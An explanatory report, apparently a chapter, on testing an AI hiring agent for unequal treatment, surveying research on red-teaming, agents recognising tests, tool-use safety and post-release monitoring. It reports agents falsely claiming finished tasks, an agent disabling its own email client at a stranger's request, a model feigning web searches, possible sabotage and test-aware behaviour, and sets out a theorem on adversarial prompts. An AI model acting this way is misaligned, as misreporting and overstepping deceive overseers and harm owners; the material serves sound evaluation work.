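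This design can reveal unequal treatment that appears only when two conditions occur together, but it can miss unequal treatment that requires three conditions, such as a forged register entry, Portuguese and reasoning turned off. The four factors have 154 three-way combinations, and 20 cases can include at most 80 of them. The firm could add cases for the combinations it considers most dangerous.

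A test built from chosen factors leaves out any factor the tester hasn't noticed. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would sabotage safety research, using scenarios built from four factors: the purpose of the research, the activity, whether the work might change the model itself, and whether the model worked alone. The results turned out to depend also on the instructions given to a second model, which ran the tests. These instructions pressed it to find misbehaviour, so it sometimes turned a harmless task about improving mathematical ability into one about doing pupils' homework for them, which the tested models sometimes refused. The researchers then had to write a version of the scenarios without that pressure.

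### Why a complete checklist is not coverage

A category in a taxonomy, such as "memory poisoning", can contain any number of attacks. If the invented firm ran ten attacks in each of the Cloud Security Alliance guide's twelve categories, it could cover every category using only English reference letters, without testing the other four routes or the other two languages. The firm should therefore record the conditions of each attack as well as its category.

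A taxonomy may also omit an important kind of failure. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a failure in OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had carried out a search. The researchers later found that an automated audit of the model's responses to real conversations would have revealed this before release. This is only one success, found in retrospect, and it involved a fairly common behaviour.

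The failure was hard to predict even after it had been named. The researchers forecast that GPT-5.4 would fail in the same way in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations, but the actual figure was 35.2. They attribute most of the error to differences between the test environment and the real service.

A partial remedy is to have someone read a random sample of complete runs without working from a list of categories. In the invented firm, that person might notice that the agent writes longer memory notes about some applicants than others, a difference that no category in the firm's specification covers.

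### Harms the testers did not think of

Testers choose which groups to compare and what counts as harm, so they can overlook problems they have never faced themselves. For example, an applicant to the invented firm may hold a certificate in a former surname. If the agent looks up her current name in the register, it finds no record and rejects her. Women change their names at marriage more often than men, so the error would affect them more. The firm's matched sets would miss it if its fictional applicants always had the same name in the application and the register.

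In *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) open red-teaming to the public to try to address two criticisms. One is that in-house teams may know too much about the system, favour the developer's own categories of harm, or lack diversity. The other is that popular taxonomies are too general to apply directly to a particular place and use.

The first of three red-teaming exercises in 2024 ran alongside a pilot by the US standards agency NIST and was open to any adult living in the United States. The 457 people who enrolled tried to make language models give harmful advice about food, produce nonsensical travel plans or reveal the plots of films. Testers for the second exercise came from the 30 highest scorers in the first, and were asked to judge a taxonomy of risks as well as attack the systems. The third, run with a Singapore government agency, tested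 for bias across nine countries and languages.

The Singapore exercise is the most relevant to a hiring agent, since a tester from one country may not recognise a stereotype from another. But the paper describes the designs in more detail than the results, and doesn't show how many problems the public found that an in-house team would have missed. Choosing testers by their scores also favours people who are good at breaking systems, and they may not be the people most exposed to the harm.

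A red-teaming exercise can enroll many people and still be of little use. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* warns that red-teaming becomes a performance if nobody tracks the findings, fixes the important ones and checks that the fixes haven't caused new problems. If the invented firm held a public event and then released the agent unchanged, it would gain publicity but the agent would be no safer. The paper also notes that most testing is in English, and that many employees who do this work know little about law, ethics or the relevant cultures.

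Open-ended testing can find failures that a benchmark would not test for. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues), 20 researchers spent two weeks in February 2026 trying to break live agents that had email accounts, lasting memory and control of their own virtual machines. In one of the study's eleven cases, someone other than the agent's owner asked it to keep a password secret and then to delete the email that mentioned it. The agent had no tool for deleting email, so after repeated requests it disabled its own email client and lost access to its mail. In several cases, agents reported finishing tasks when the state of the system showed they had not.

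Shapira and colleagues did not try to estimate how often such failures occur. They also gave the agents more freedom than the software's security advice recommends, so the cases show what can go wrong in a loosely controlled system. The invented firm could combine the two approaches by asking people who resemble its applicants to try the agent freely, then turning each suspected problem into matched sets. For the surname problem, it would submit the same application twice, once with the certificate in the current name and once with it in a former name.

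### From chat to tools, and from tools to real use

A model that refuses a harmful request in chat may still carry it out with tools. Gupta and colleagues looked for a cause inside five models. In four of them, the internal signal behind refusals was weaker when the model was choosing an action than when it was chatting, and a weaker signal made an unsafe tool call more likely. The weaker signal explains only part of the gap, because artificially restoring it reversed only a minority of the unsafe calls in four of the models, mostly by stopping the call.

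In a separate study of six other models, Cartagena and Teixeira tested rules that software enforced while the agent ran. The rules reduced information leaks in all six but did not detectably reduce the number of forbidden calls the models attempted. A firm that relies on such rules should count blocked attempts as well as completed ones, since any attempt the rules miss will go through.

Testing the complete agent avoids relying on chat responses to predict how it will behave when using tools. However, the agent may still behave differently in a test environment, where documents are tidy and tools never fail, than it does in real use.

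One remedy is to build tests from real conversations. Williams and colleagues took conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next response. This works well for chat but is harder for an agent, because a tool call's result may depend on files or websites that have since changed. Letting an unreleased agent act on live systems would risk the harm the test is meant to prevent.

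The researchers therefore had another model imitate the tools, using about 120,000 records of OpenAI staff working with a coding agent. They then used a third model to tell real endings from simulated ones. With a basic simulator, it mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to chance, when the simulator had access to the original conversation, a copy of the code from that date, past tool results and read-only versions of network services. Where the law permits, the invented firm could similarly replay past applications with the register's recorded replies, including its errors and delays.

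### Agents that recognise a test

If a model treats a test differently from ordinary use, the result may not carry over. Bengio and colleagues report that models more often distinguish tests from real use, which makes testing before release less reliable. They list this among the main developments of the previous year.

Williams and colleagues compared GPT-5.2's real conversations with a range of conventional tests.

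| Measure | Real conversations | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model classes the conversation as a test | 5.4% | 98.9–100% |
| The model's reasoning states that it is in a test | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8% (tests of misaligned behaviour) |
| The model reasons about how somebody will check its work | 0.12% | 0.84–76.0% |

The classifier relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. When the researchers continued real conversations instead, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in ordinary use.

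Testers can't rely on a model to say when it has recognised a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined the internal activity of six open models. For each model, it found a measure of that activity that ranked a random test prompt as more test-like than a random real one over 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses contained no sign that it had recognised a test, and the prompts with the most test-like internal activity were rarely the ones on which the model mentioned testing. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also cautions that a model's silence about testing is no evidence that it hasn't recognised a test.

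The evidence that this recognition changes behaviour is mixed. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites experiments in which altering a model's internal representation of being tested changed how often it complied with harmful requests. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes a study of Gemini agents in which measured sabotage fell almost to zero when the environment was more realistic and contained fewer nudges to misbehave. Although the study made both changes at once, it suggests that an artificial test can exaggerate a problem as well as hide one. Heidari and colleagues recount that an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

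Other results suggest that noticing a test has little effect. In Kaplan's study of drift, the questions that looked most like tests showed no less drift than the others. One version of the model mentioned testing on 75% of questions, more than any other version, and did not drift at all. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) compared how models' written reasoning reflected a preference from a user and one from a tool. Excluding runs in which a model mentioned being in a test did not remove the difference between the two, which grew slightly in some models.

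These findings are compatible because recognising a test, mentioning it and acting on it are separate things. The evidence that recognition has little effect comes mainly from what models wrote or how test-like a question looked, so it could miss a model that recognised a test without saying so. Kaplan also notes that this evidence doesn't rule out a model that hides its behaviour on purpose. None of these studies measured whether recognising a test makes an agent treat social groups more equally.

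Souly and colleagues distinguish two sources of clues that a model is being tested, the task and the environment. When their improved scaffold ran ordinary programming tasks, models could barely tell the results from real use, and the best was right only 62% of the time. The sabotage tasks still looked like tests, partly because few models face such situations in practice. A hiring firm has an advantage here because the invented agent reads applications every day. That task doesn't reveal the test, so the firm can concentrate on clues in the environment.

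To check whether the test environment looks real, the firm could give a separate model two applications at a time, one real and one fictional, and ask which is the test. If the model is right 90% of the time because every fictional applicant lives in the same street, the firm can vary the addresses and try again. It could also run its matched sets in two forms, one realistic and one labelled as a test. A larger gap between groups in the realistic form would suggest that the agent behaves better when it recognises a test.

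### What a theorem about adversarial prompts shows

Some limits don't depend on how good the test is. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) proved that, under certain assumptions, for any bad behaviour a model is capable of, however rare, there is a prompt that will bring it out.

The proof treats the model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and a badly behaved part. Before any prompt, the bad part has a small weight α. Every sentence has a score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and the bad part's average score is no higher than some negative number γ, whatever the prompt. The two parts must also differ enough that a sentence from the bad part is evidence of which part is writing, and the average strength of that evidence, β, must stay above zero as the text grows.

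An attacker can then feed the model sentences that the bad part would be likely to write. Each one raises the odds that the bad part will write the next, by a factor of about *e*^β on average. To bring the model's average score within ε of γ or lower, the attacker needs a prompt of about

(1 ÷ β) × (ln(1 ÷ α) + ln(1 ÷ ε) + ln 4)

sentences. Suppose the bad part has a weight of one in a million, β is 2 and ε is 0.1. Nine sentences are enough. If training makes the bad part a thousand times rarer, the attacker needs only 13, because the length depends on the logarithm of α.

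A system prompt that encourages good behaviour means an attack must be longer to succeed, roughly in proportion to the system prompt's length. Generating several responses and choosing the best also increases the length required, but only with the logarithm of the number of responses.

Wolf and colleagues tried the method on Llama 2 13B. They couldn't extract the bad part from the model, so they trained a copy to behave badly and used sentences the copy wrote as the prompt. About three sentences were enough to shift the original model's behaviour, and a standard safety prompt delayed the shift by about one sentence. They found the same pattern for disagreeable behaviour and hostility to immigration.

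The theorem shows that a prompt exists, but not how easily an attacker without a suitable copy could find it. It assumes that the model's weights stay fixed and that the attacker can write enough text. It also assumes that the behaviour divides into two distinguishable parts, which nobody has shown for a current model. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that limiting the length of prompts could protect a model in theory.

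A deployed agent can have defences outside the model, such as rules in its control code, which no prompt can change. The theorem fits unequal treatment less well than hostile language, because it is about scores for single sentences rather than matched decisions. The theorem still implies that training a model to behave badly less often, or testing it with more prompts, doesn't show that no harmful prompt remains.

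### What monitoring after release can add

Monitoring covers the applications, attackers and tool failures that the agent actually encounters. It also lets a firm check its predictions, as OpenAI's researchers did by repeating their measurements after each release. For behaviours whose rate had changed by at least half, they had predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. But across all the behaviours measured in GPT-5.4, their forecasts were no better than assuming that nothing would change.

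Their results also suggest that monitoring has to continue. Typical behaviour varied more while a single model was in service than between one model and the next, although changes to system prompts may account for some of that variation. Their data also left out traffic through the API, which a firm with its own agent would normally use, so the invented firm couldn't rely on its provider's figures.

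Monitoring can miss rare failures, just as tests do. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

Bias is particularly hard to see in live records, because each applicant applies under one name and nobody knows what the agent would have decided under another. The firm can compare selection rates if it knows applicants' groups, but a difference may come from the mix of applicants. Small differences also take time to detect. Suppose the agent advances 48% of group A and 41% of group B, and each group sends 200 applications a month. The firm would need about 790 applications from each group, or nearly four months' worth, for an 80% chance of detecting the gap. By then, about 55 fewer people in group B would have advanced than at group A's rate.

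The firm can shorten that delay by running a few fictional matched sets every week through an isolated copy of the live agent, including its current memory. It should also let rejected applicants request human review, because an applicant whose certificate is in a former name may notice the mistake long before it affects any selection rate.
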